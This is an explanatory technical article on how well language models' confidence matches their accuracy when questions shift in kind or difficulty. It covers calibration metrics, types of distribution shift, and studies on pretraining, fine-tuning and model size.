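# Language Model Calibration under Distribution Shift and in Unfamiliar Domains

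## What does calibration mean, and what counts as a distribution shift?

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a predictor is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. The same test applies to large language models, where confidence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model assigns to its answer being correct. A model is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its share of correct answers.

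Each finding about neural network calibration concerns particular models on particular questions, asked in a particular way, so studies can reach opposite verdicts without contradicting one another. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an old five-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested three early language models (T5, BART and GPT-2) on question answering and found their probabilities poorly calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that models of up to 52 billion parameters were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice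 questions, provided that the prompt listed the options by letter.

Developers now seldom report calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

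### The definition and the questions behind it

Let $X$ be a question, $Y$ the right answer, $\hat{Y}$ the model's answer and $\hat{P}$ its confidence. On the definition that Guo and colleagues use, the model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct. This share is defined over a joint distribution of questions and correct answers, so a model that is calibrated on one set of questions may not be calibrated on another, and a claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the questions. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) accordingly uses the term "calibrated with respect to a distribution $D$".

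A model can be calibrated on one mix of questions and overconfident on another. Suppose a model gives every answer confidence 0.8, and gets 90% of general trivia questions right but only 40% of questions about drug doses. On a test set with four trivia questions to every dosing question, it is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Then a pharmacy adopts the model, and the proportions reverse. The model and the individual questions are the same, but it is now right only 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50% of the time, still with confidence 0.8.

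Calibration is a property of a set of answers, and it is separate from accuracy. A model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time satisfies the definition, but its probabilities don't help anyone decide which answers to check. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also defines a stricter version, in which the probability of every possible answer, not just the top one, must match its frequency. Only the weaker version is practical for open questions, because they have no fixed list of possible answers.

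### Where the number comes from

An image classifier outputs a probability for each class, whereas a language model outputs text, so researchers use several kinds of signals to estimate its confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) divides these signals into those that require only the text the model returns and those that require access to its internal numbers.

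Token probability is the most direct signal. The model assigns a probability to each token of its answer given the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Multiplying token probabilities tends to give longer answers smaller products, so researchers often take the $T$-th root to compare answers of different lengths. This method needs access to token probabilities, but *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) points out that companies often withhold them when they offer a model only through a programming interface. The method is also weaker on open questions, because the model has to split its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

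Kadavath and colleagues got around this by asking a second question. They showed the model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false, and used the probability the model gave to "true", which they call P(True). This method also needs token probabilities, but only for one token. P(True) was poorly calibrated and hovered around 50% until they added worked examples to the prompt, which made its calibration reasonably good.

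Verbalized confidence is the number or phrase a model produces when asked how sure it is. An ordinary user can get it, because it requires only text. Sampling agreement also requires only text. The researcher asks the same question several times and counts how often the answers agree. The repetition takes extra computation, which Yang and colleagues put at 2 to 20 times that of a single answer, or more, for some methods of this type.

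A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict whether a model's answer is correct from its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing the answer). Probes require labelled examples and access to the activations, which in practice means that the model's weights are published or the researchers work at the company that developed it. In a related method, Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model and trained the whole model, rather than just a small classifier, to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone.

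P(IK) estimates how likely a model is to answer a question correctly, while P(True) estimates how likely a particular answer is to be correct. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between a model's expected success on a question over many attempts and its confidence in one response. The two can differ when the model answers the same question correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others.

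A result about one signal may not hold for another. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the direction in a model's activations that carries information about accuracy is nearly perpendicular to the direction that governs its verbalized confidence (cosine similarity below 0.04). Papers also sometimes use the same label for different measures. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), "self-consistency" is the average verbalized confidence among the attempts that gave the majority answer, rather than the share of attempts that agreed.

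### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between the share correct and the average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin $B_m$ weighted by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

A plot of share correct against confidence, bin by bin, is a reliability diagram, and a calibrated model lies on its diagonal. The Brier score dispenses with bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

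$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better on both. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so subtracting 0.3 from every confidence doesn't change it.

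Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.8. All five answers at 0.9 are right, and all five at 0.8 are wrong.

| Confidence | Answers | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |

There are 25 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher confidence in all 25, so AUROC is 1. Yet ECE is 0.45, and a user who accepts every answer with confidence above 0.75 will accept all five wrong ones. The Brier score is (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.325, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by giving 0.5 every time. That model would also have an ECE of 0 on these ten questions, even though its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

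The example also shows that ECE depends on how answers are binned. If all ten answers go into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.85 and the share correct is 0.5, so ECE drops from 0.45 to 0.35 with no change in the model. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use bins with equal numbers of answers, so small differences in ECE between papers may come only from the binning. The Brier score avoids this problem, but it combines calibration with discrimination, and a high score alone does not show which of the two is poor.

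Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that, of two models with 90% accuracy, the calibrated one is more useful because its confidence warns users of its mistakes. Calibration alone doesn't seem to guarantee this. A model with 90% accuracy that gives every answer 0.9 confidence is calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Warning users requires discrimination, which means giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

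Real models also show a gap between ranking and calibration, though it is less stark than in the ten answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with verbalized confidence in a model that forecasts news events. The two signals ranked the forecasts almost equally well (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758), but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for verbalized confidence. When the model stated a confidence of 0.93, its forecasts came true 70% of the time.

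Kadavath and colleagues tested a shift in which the questions also change. They trained a P(IK) estimator only on trivia and tested it on other tasks. It ranked arithmetic questions better than trivia questions (AUROC 0.928 against 0.864), but its Brier score was worse on arithmetic (0.194 against 0.151). When they added arithmetic and other tasks to the training data, the Brier score on arithmetic fell to 0.042, while AUROC, already high, rose to 0.987. The original problem on arithmetic therefore appears to have been mostly the size of the scores rather than their order. On a task that asks for the missing last word of a passage, both the ranking and the scores were poor (AUROC 0.606, Brier score 0.431), because the estimator gave low scores to nearly everything. Much of the miscalibration on new tasks was underconfidence, so a shift does not always cause overconfidence.

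### Three ways for the questions to change

The source distribution is the distribution of questions used to measure or fit a model's calibration, and the target distribution is the distribution of questions on which people then use the model. A distribution shift is any difference between the two. Yang and colleagues set out the standard classification, which groups shifts by which part of the relation between an input $x$ and its label $y$ stays fixed. For calibration, $x$ can be the question together with the model's answer, and $y$ can be whether that answer is correct.

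In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but the chance of being right on any given input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. In the pharmacy example, the model gets more dosing questions and less trivia, but it is as likely as before to answer any given question correctly.

In a label shift, the share of correct answers $p(y)$ changes, but correct and wrong answers each look the same as before. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and someone makes a harder test by randomly removing half of the questions it got right. The model now gets 40 of 60 right, or 67%, and an answer that had a 0.8 probability of being correct on the old test has a 0.67 probability on the new one. *Shift Happens* (2021) explains that Bayes' theorem gives this correction if the new share is known.

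In a concept shift, the right answer to the same question changes. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model trained before 2023 that is asked which team Lionel Messi plays for. It may favour Paris Saint-Germain, although the right answer has become Inter Miami. The question is worded the same before and after the change, so the model cannot detect the change from the question alone.

The categories are less distinct in practice. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows that the same change can meet the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift unless a further condition is added. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, the two cannot be distinguished from data alone. Distinguishing them requires outside knowledge of what changed. In real use, several things also tend to change at once. *Agentic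 AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician who asks about a new drug in an unfamiliar patient population, where the knowledge, the domain and the task format are all new.

### Out of which distribution?

Papers often call a question "out of distribution" (OOD) when it differs from what a model has seen before. The phrase has a fairly clear meaning for a classifier with a fixed training set, but it is much harder to apply to a model whose training text covers a large part of the web. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) observes that it is difficult to say what corpora of this size leave out, and many developers do not disclose their data at all. A supposedly new test may therefore have been in the training data. According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*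 (2024), a fall in accuracy on it then measures the distance to the fine-tuning and pretraining data combined, not the distance the experimenter meant to measure.

Wang and colleagues add that a language model has no single training distribution, because each stage of training uses its own data. Developers first pretrain the model on general text, then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and responses, and then adjust it further, often with human preferences. They call an input OOD for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data in some specified sense, for instance if its probability falls below a threshold. A programming request in an odd format may be likely under the pretraining data but unlikely under the fine-tuning data. If the model then fails, the problem is in following the instruction, and more knowledge of programming would not help.

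In practice, researchers use substitute definitions of OOD. The most useful one for calibration counts a question as OOD if it comes from outside the data used to fit or check the model's confidence. Kadavath and colleagues use this definition when they move from trivia to arithmetic. It requires no knowledge of the pretraining data, and it matches the definition of calibration, which refers only to a distribution of questions. Its drawback is that the model may know the "new" material very well.

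Another substitute is to treat the fine-tuning data as in-distribution. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) argues that a model pretrained on trillions of tokens plausibly covers the breadth of human language, so it uses the pretrained model to represent everything outside the fine-tuning set.

Dates give a clearer way to identify a distribution shift, because a model's training data contain little or nothing about events after its training cutoff. *LUNA* (2023) describes test sets built from text published after a given date, and warns that they soon go out of date as new models arrive. It also describes rewriting modern English in the style of Shakespeare as a substitute. This seems weaker because, although the rewritten text differs greatly from the original test set, it is probably similar to text on the web, which includes plenty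 of Shakespeare.

Rarity in the training data is closest to what most people mean by "unfamiliar", but it is also the hardest to check. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) controlled for it by training a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories that should contain no typing errors, and then introducing errors into a chosen percentage of the words. The model had almost certainly never seen a typing error, and changing the percentage changed the size of the shift. Nobody can do this with a commercial chatbot without training a new one.

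## Why can calibration fail when the questions change?

The arithmetic of the pharmacy example extends to any mix of questions. If $w$ is the share of familiar questions (trivia, 90% right) and the rest are unfamiliar (drug doses, 40% right), the model's accuracy is

$$0.9w + 0.4(1 - w) = 0.4 + 0.5w.$$

The model's confidence is always 0.8, so it is calibrated only on the original test's mix, where $w = 0.8$. At $w = 0.3$, its accuracy is 0.27 + 0.28 = 0.55, so it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. On familiar questions alone, it is underconfident by 10 points. Its ECE of 0 on the original test therefore depended as much on the mix of questions as on the model.

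### The condition for calibration to survive

Let $C$ be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is calibrated on the source distribution stays calibrated on the target distribution if, for every confidence $p$ that it uses there,

$$P_{\text{target}}(C = 1 \mid \hat{P} = p) = P_{\text{source}}(C = 1 \mid \hat{P} = p).$$

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, call a classifier that meets this kind of condition across several domains invariant.

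One might expect every covariate shift to satisfy the condition, because the chance of being right on any given question doesn't change. But the condition is about confidence levels, and one confidence level can cover very different questions. Among the answers with confidence $p$, the share correct is an average over the kinds of question $g$ that end up there:

$$P(C = 1 \mid \hat{P} = p) = \sum_g P(g \mid \hat{P} = p)\, a_g(p),$$

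where $a_g(p)$ is the accuracy on questions of kind $g$ at that confidence. If only the proportions of the kinds change, every $a_g(p)$ stays put but the weights move. The average is safe from any change of weights only if $a_g(p)$ is the same for every kind.

A model that assigned 0.9 confidence to familiar questions and 0.4 to unfamiliar ones would therefore stay calibrated on any mix of the two. On the original 80/20 test, this model and the one that always gives 0.8 both have an ECE of 0, but their AUROCs are 0.75 and 0.5, respectively.

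Accuracy can also fall when the rule for the right answer stays the same. Dan, Bastani and Roth (2022), in *Understanding Robust Generalization in Learning Regular Languages*, trained a small network to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of zeros. It was right on every training string. They then changed the probabilities used to generate the test strings, which made the strings longer on average. The larger the change, the more accuracy fell. Any confidence score that had matched the original accuracy would have had to fall too to stay calibrated.

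### Calibrating on several domains at once

In an example from Wald and colleagues, a classifier gives a group of patients at two hospitals a 0.9 probability of being ill. At one hospital 85% of these patients are ill, and at the other 95%. If each hospital supplies half of the patients, 90% are ill overall and the classifier looks calibrated, although its probability is wrong at both hospitals. Wald and colleagues take such a difference between hospitals as a sign that the classifier may rely on features whose meaning varies from place to place, such as the marks technicians put on X-rays.

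If the classifier is calibrated in each hospital, it is also calibrated on any mixture of their patients. Among patients given a confidence of 0.9, 90% are ill in each hospital, so 90% are ill in any mixture. This would solve the pharmacy's problem if its questions are all of kinds on which someone has already checked that the model is calibrated. The model could still be miscalibrated on a kind of question that nobody checked.

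Guaranteeing calibration beyond mixtures of the training domains takes much stronger assumptions. Wald and colleagues prove that a linear classifier calibrated on enough domains must ignore the unstable features, and will therefore be calibrated on new domains too. The proof assumes normally distributed features, no concept shift, and more than twice as many domains as unstable features, so 50 unstable features would require over 100 domains. In their experiments, penalizing miscalibration in each training hospital raised a tumour classifier's accuracy at an unseen hospital from 66.7% to 75.8%. This gain is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the classifier was also calibrated there.

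A different argument for using many domains concerns overlap. As Gong, Lin and colleagues show in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021), the possible gap between a calibration loss on the calibration data and the same loss on the target grows with the variance of the ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{target}}(x)}{P_{\text{calibration}}(x)}.$$

In the pharmacy example, the mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions shifts from 80/20 to 30/70. The ratio is 0.375 for familiar questions and 3.5 for unfamiliar ones, with a variance of 1.56. If the calibration set had been split evenly, the ratios would be 0.6 and 1.4, and the variance only 0.16. Pooling several domains makes the calibration set more likely to contain questions similar to each target question. If it contains no questions of some kind, the ratio for that kind is unbounded and the result provides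 no guarantee.

### Why confidence stays high on unfamiliar questions

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that the model gives similar confidence to familiar and unfamiliar questions. Researchers have proposed explanations for why it might do so, based on the network's architecture, pretraining and fine-tuning.

The architectural explanation comes from image classifiers. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks whose units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function on each. When an input is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, it eventually stays in one region. In almost every direction, the top class's score then pulls ahead of the others in proportion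 to $\alpha$, and confidence tends to 1. For example, with two classes and a lead of $0.5\alpha$, the confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-0.5\alpha})$, which is 0.62 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.993 at $\alpha = 10$.

Real images can't go that far out, because their pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues also tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. Its average confidence was 0.949 on its own test images and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. Confidence did fall, but by only 15 points, which was too little given that accuracy fell from 91% to zero. When Hein and colleagues added random noise images to the training and required low confidence near them, confidence on house numbers fell to 0.263. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like those in CIFAR-10, it was still 0.764.

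It is doubtful how much of this applies to language models. The theorem doesn't cover them, because they read tokens from a fixed vocabulary and their attention layers are not piecewise linear. Hein and colleagues also show that high confidence far from the training data depends on the architecture. In an older design that compares each input with stored training examples, the predicted probabilities approach equality across all classes as inputs move far from the data.

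*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why base models, which developers have trained only to predict text, should be calibrated. The researchers measure confidence with a form of sampling agreement, in which they sample 50 answers to each question, group them by meaning and take the share of the largest group. Suppose a model gives its top answer 70% but is right only 60% of the time. If we treat each answer as either right or wrong, lowering the 70% to 60% would cut the average log loss, the quantity that training minimizes, from 0.696 to 0.673. Training should already have made such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a distribution exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss on that distribution.

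The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. It requires the model to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed. A long chain of reasoning breaks this requirement because the answer depends on steps the model has not yet written. In more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. Models further tuned to follow instructions were often miscalibrated, typically overconfident. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration from reinforcement learning or preference tuning, so it doesn't cover most of the chatbots people use, even on familiar questions.

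Training lowers the average loss over all the pretraining text, which may leave a model poorly calibrated on the dosing questions a pharmacist cares about. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that their argument requires the loss to be hard to improve on each test set separately. They assume this holds if the test set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining data. For example, suppose a model is 90% confident in its answers to dosing questions but only 40% of them are right. This error adds about 0.75 to the log loss per dosing question. If one question in five is about doses, fixing the error lowers the average loss by 0.15. If it is one in 10,000, the average falls by only 0.000075, so training may barely correct the error. Nakkiran and colleagues also exclude TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A model that fits human text well will presumably give a popular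 falsehood a high probability.

### What fine-tuning teaches a model to do when it lacks the answer

Fine-tuning can determine what happens on questions that pretraining did not cover. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the observation that a model can't easily learn the right answer to a fine-tuning example that goes beyond its knowledge. It can still lower its loss on such examples by learning one blind guess that suits them on average:

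$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}\bigl(P(y), s_i\bigr),$$

where $s_i$ is the target response or reward for example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. The guess does not depend on the question. Their hypothesis is that the model falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic and professional subjects. When the right answers to the unfamiliar training examples were spread evenly over A to D, the model's predicted probabilities on unfamiliar test questions approached 25% for each letter. When those answers were half B and half C, they approached 50% each for B and C. If the right answers on a test are spread evenly over the four letters, a blind guess is right about 25% of the time, so the even training data would leave the model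 roughly calibrated on unfamiliar questions, while the B-and-C data would leave it overconfident by about 25 percentage points.

The same happened with models trained to judge whether an answer is correct, whose output is in effect a confidence score. If all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, the scores for unfamiliar answers drifted towards 1, whether or not the answers were right, and if the examples were all wrong answers, the scores drifted towards 0. An unfamiliar question can therefore make a model overconfident or underconfident, depending on the unfamiliar examples in its training data.

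Rewards work in a similar way. With +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, a blind guess among four options scores −1.75 on average. Kang and colleagues found that the model guessed on unfamiliar questions when "I don't know" also scored −3, and declined to answer when it scored 0. This is good evidence that training can set the default response, though it comes from one fairly small model. Kang and colleagues also leave open how models handle partly familiar questions, which probably include many that people ask.

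### Hard questions or unfamiliar ones?

A model can also be overconfident on questions that are merely hard. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of verbalized confidence in eleven models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across five existing question sets and a new one, LifeEval, the models' average stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

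LifeEval changes the difficulty of a question and almost nothing else. Each question gives the model a person's sex and minimum age, then asks it to estimate the age at which the person will die and state its confidence that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. With a margin of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, while the actual probability was 92.0%. Psychologists have long known that people are also overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect.

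It follows whenever confidence moves less than accuracy. Suppose that confidence is $a + b \times \text{accuracy}$, with $b$ below 1. Overconfidence is then

$$a - (1 - b) \times \text{accuracy},$$

which is positive when accuracy is low and negative when it is high. A line through the averages for the 1-year and 20-year margins has $b \approx 0.56$ and crosses from overconfidence to underconfidence at an accuracy of about 66%. Michael and colleagues attribute the pattern to noise in confidence as a signal of accuracy. A model that can only partly tell hard questions from easy ones will give both something close to its average. That explanation is a little strained for LifeEval, where the margin is stated in the question.

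Michael and colleagues found that models differed greatly in how fast their overconfidence rose with difficulty. On their scale, 0 means that confidence falls as fast as accuracy when questions get harder, and 1 means, roughly, that confidence doesn't change. The average was 0.168 for the five reasoning models and 0.732 for the six chat models, with Claude Haiku 3 at 0.996. Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables, since an automated judge found strong signs of this in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses. But it found them in only 0.1% of responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which still scored 0.180, so memorization can't be the whole explanation. Averages can also hide the effect of difficulty. Claude Sonnet 3.7's mean confidence on LifeEval was 53.1%, close to its mean score of 54.5%, even though it became more overconfident as questions got harder.

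None of the LifeEval questions is on a new subject, so when a study finds overconfidence in a new field, the cause may be only that the field is hard. If difficulty alone explained overconfidence, a model should have about the same confidence on any two question sets where its accuracy is the same. The results of Michael and colleagues on the other sets allow a rough test of this. BoolQ has true-or-false trivia questions, SAT-EN has reading comprehension questions and LSAT-AR has logic puzzles.

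| Model | Question set | Correct (%) | Confidence (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | BoolQ | 85.3 | 93.3 | +8.0 |
| GPT-4o | SAT-EN | 93.1 | 79.4 | −13.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LSAT-AR | 95.3 | 99.7 | +4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SAT-EN | 94.2 | 87.1 | −7.2 |

All eleven models were more accurate on SAT-EN than on BoolQ but less confident, though for Llama 3.1 8B the difference in confidence is tiny. This could not happen if confidence always rose with accuracy, even slightly. The answer format may explain some of the difference, since the models stated a single number on BoolQ but had to divide 100% among four options on SAT-EN. Format is less likely to explain DeepSeek-R1's results on LSAT-AR and SAT-EN, because it divided its confidence among the options on both. Its accuracy on the two was almost equal, but its confidence differed by nearly 13 points. The sets are small (86 and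 173 questions after cleaning), but a difference of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

Difficulty therefore explains part, but not all, of what researchers report as the effect of a shift. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity, a study would have to compare the new questions with familiar ones on which the model is equally accurate. Comparing ECE before and after the shift isn't enough, because a change in ECE could come from harder questions, less familiar ones, or both.

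## Do pretraining and larger models make calibration more robust?

Larger models get more questions right, and this alone tends to narrow the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. They may still be no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and their confidence may still not fall far enough when the questions become unfamiliar. Papers often report all of these improvements as "better calibration". There is strong evidence that larger models are more accurate, mixed evidence that they rank answers better, and little evidence that size alone keeps confidence at the right level after a shift.

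### Early results on shifted data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on photographs distorted in 16 ways, at five intensities. As the distortion grew, accuracy fell and ECE rose, and good calibration on ordinary test images usually didn't carry over to distorted ones. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, held up best. To check whether this was because ensembles have more parameters, the researchers doubled the number of filters (pattern detectors) in a single network. At medium to strong distortion, the larger network was no more accurate and no better calibrated than the original.

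Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested whether pretraining helps calibration. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models with 110 million parameters each, on one dataset and tested them on another for the same task. They did the same with smaller networks without such pretraining, including ESIM. The table gives ECE in percentage points, before and after the shift.

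| Task | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI → MNLI) | 1.33 → 12.78 | 2.54 → 7.03 | 1.93 → 3.62 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (Quora → Twitter) | 3.65 → 8.38 | 2.71 → 8.51 | 2.33 → 9.55 |
| Which continuation is most plausible? (SWAG → HellaSWAG) | 7.01 → 19.57 | 2.49 → 12.62 | 1.76 → 11.93 |

Every shift raised ECE. The pretrained models were much better calibrated than ESIM after two of the three shifts and slightly worse after the shift to Twitter. RoBERTa, which has the same number of parameters as BERT but more extensive pretraining, was better calibrated than BERT after two of the three shifts.

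ESIM and the pretrained BERT can be compared at nearly equal accuracy on HellaSWAG, where they got 32.1% and 34.5% of the questions right. BERT's lower ECE there must come mostly from lower confidence. A model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE, so BERT's average confidence was at least 76.9% on SWAG and at most 47.1% on HellaSWAG. It fell by about 30 points or more, but not by enough to match the 45-point fall in accuracy.

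Desai and Durrett also lowered confidence during training with label smoothing, which sets the target for the right answer at 90% instead of 100%. With label smoothing, RoBERTa's ECE fell from 11.93 to 2.14 on HellaSWAG but rose from 1.76 to 8.81 on SWAG. The method seems to have lowered confidence everywhere, which helps only if the new questions are hard.

### Larger language models

Kadavath and colleagues compared base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on the multiple-choice questions in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. In almost all cases, larger models had lower ECE. Across tasks, they saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE. If the models' confidence had been equally high on every task, ECE would have been lowest on the tasks with the highest accuracy, so their confidence probably followed task difficulty to some extent.

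This calibration depended on the format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got much worse, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely.

Kadavath and colleagues trained an estimator, P(IK), to predict whether the model knows the answer to a question. It transferred only partly from trivia to other tasks, though larger versions ranked questions better on arithmetic, programming and the missing-word task. They also tested the largest version on school mathematics problems. With training only on trivia, its AUROC on these problems was 0.624 and it was mostly underconfident. Adding the three other tasks to the training data raised the AUROC to 0.752 and improved calibration, but the estimator became overconfident. Neither training set included the mathematics problems, so whether the estimator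 was overconfident or underconfident on an unfamiliar task depended on which other tasks it was trained on.

Such an estimator might learn only which questions are hard in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of roughly equal ability but different pretraining data, and found that each was better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The estimators therefore seem to have learned something specific to each model, although the effect was small.

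### The case against "larger is better calibrated"

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, dispute that size and pretraining improve calibration. They fine-tuned T5 and RoBERTa while varying dataset difficulty, the number of training examples, training steps and adjustable parameters, model size, and whether the model had been pretrained. All six factors affect how closely a model fits its training data. As the fit improves, accuracy and confidence both rise at first, and ECE goes up or down depending on which rises faster. Eventually accuracy levels off while confidence keeps rising, so ECE grows.

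Suppose a larger model raises accuracy on a hard test from 50% to 70% and confidence from 75% to 85%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 25 points to 15. On an easy test, the same increase in size might raise accuracy from 90% to 91% and confidence from 94% to 98%, so the gap grows from 4 points to 7. Chen and colleagues use this difference to explain the earlier favourable results on BIG-Bench, where accuracy still had a lot of room to improve.

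They also found that average confidence in wrong answers rose with size and with pretraining, and took this as a sign that models do not learn to become calibrated. This measure can be misleading because it can differ between two calibrated models. If one gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and the other gives every answer 0.9, their average confidence in wrong answers is also 0.6 and 0.9. The rise in ECE after accuracy has levelled off is better evidence for their view.

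The studies also tested different things, so their findings can all be true. Kadavath and colleagues used the probabilities of base models given at most a few examples of each task in the prompt, while Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their models, sometimes well past the point where accuracy stopped improving. Desai and Durrett compared pretrained models with much smaller networks and measured ECE rather than confidence in wrong answers. Fine-tuning may also explain why Dan and Roth (2021), as reported in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023), found that smaller pretrained models gave more reliable predictions than larger ones.

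Pretraining did little to keep T5's confidence close to its accuracy under distribution shift. On MNLI, the dataset used for fine-tuning, its accuracy was 86.5% and its confidence was 94.9%. On ANLI, a much harder dataset for the same task, accuracy fell 55 points to 31.3%, while confidence fell only 9 points to 85.6%.

Chen and colleagues then tried the reverse, fine-tuning T5 on a hard set of sentiment questions and testing it on two easier sets. They report that ECE fell, but with ordinary fine-tuning it fell on only one set, from 8.4 to 4.5 points, and rose slightly on the other, to 8.7. Neither shift harmed calibration nearly as much as the shift to ANLI did.

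### What later training changes

Developers often adjust a model to human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), this kind of training tends to make a model put nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not it is right. Instruction tuning has a related effect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

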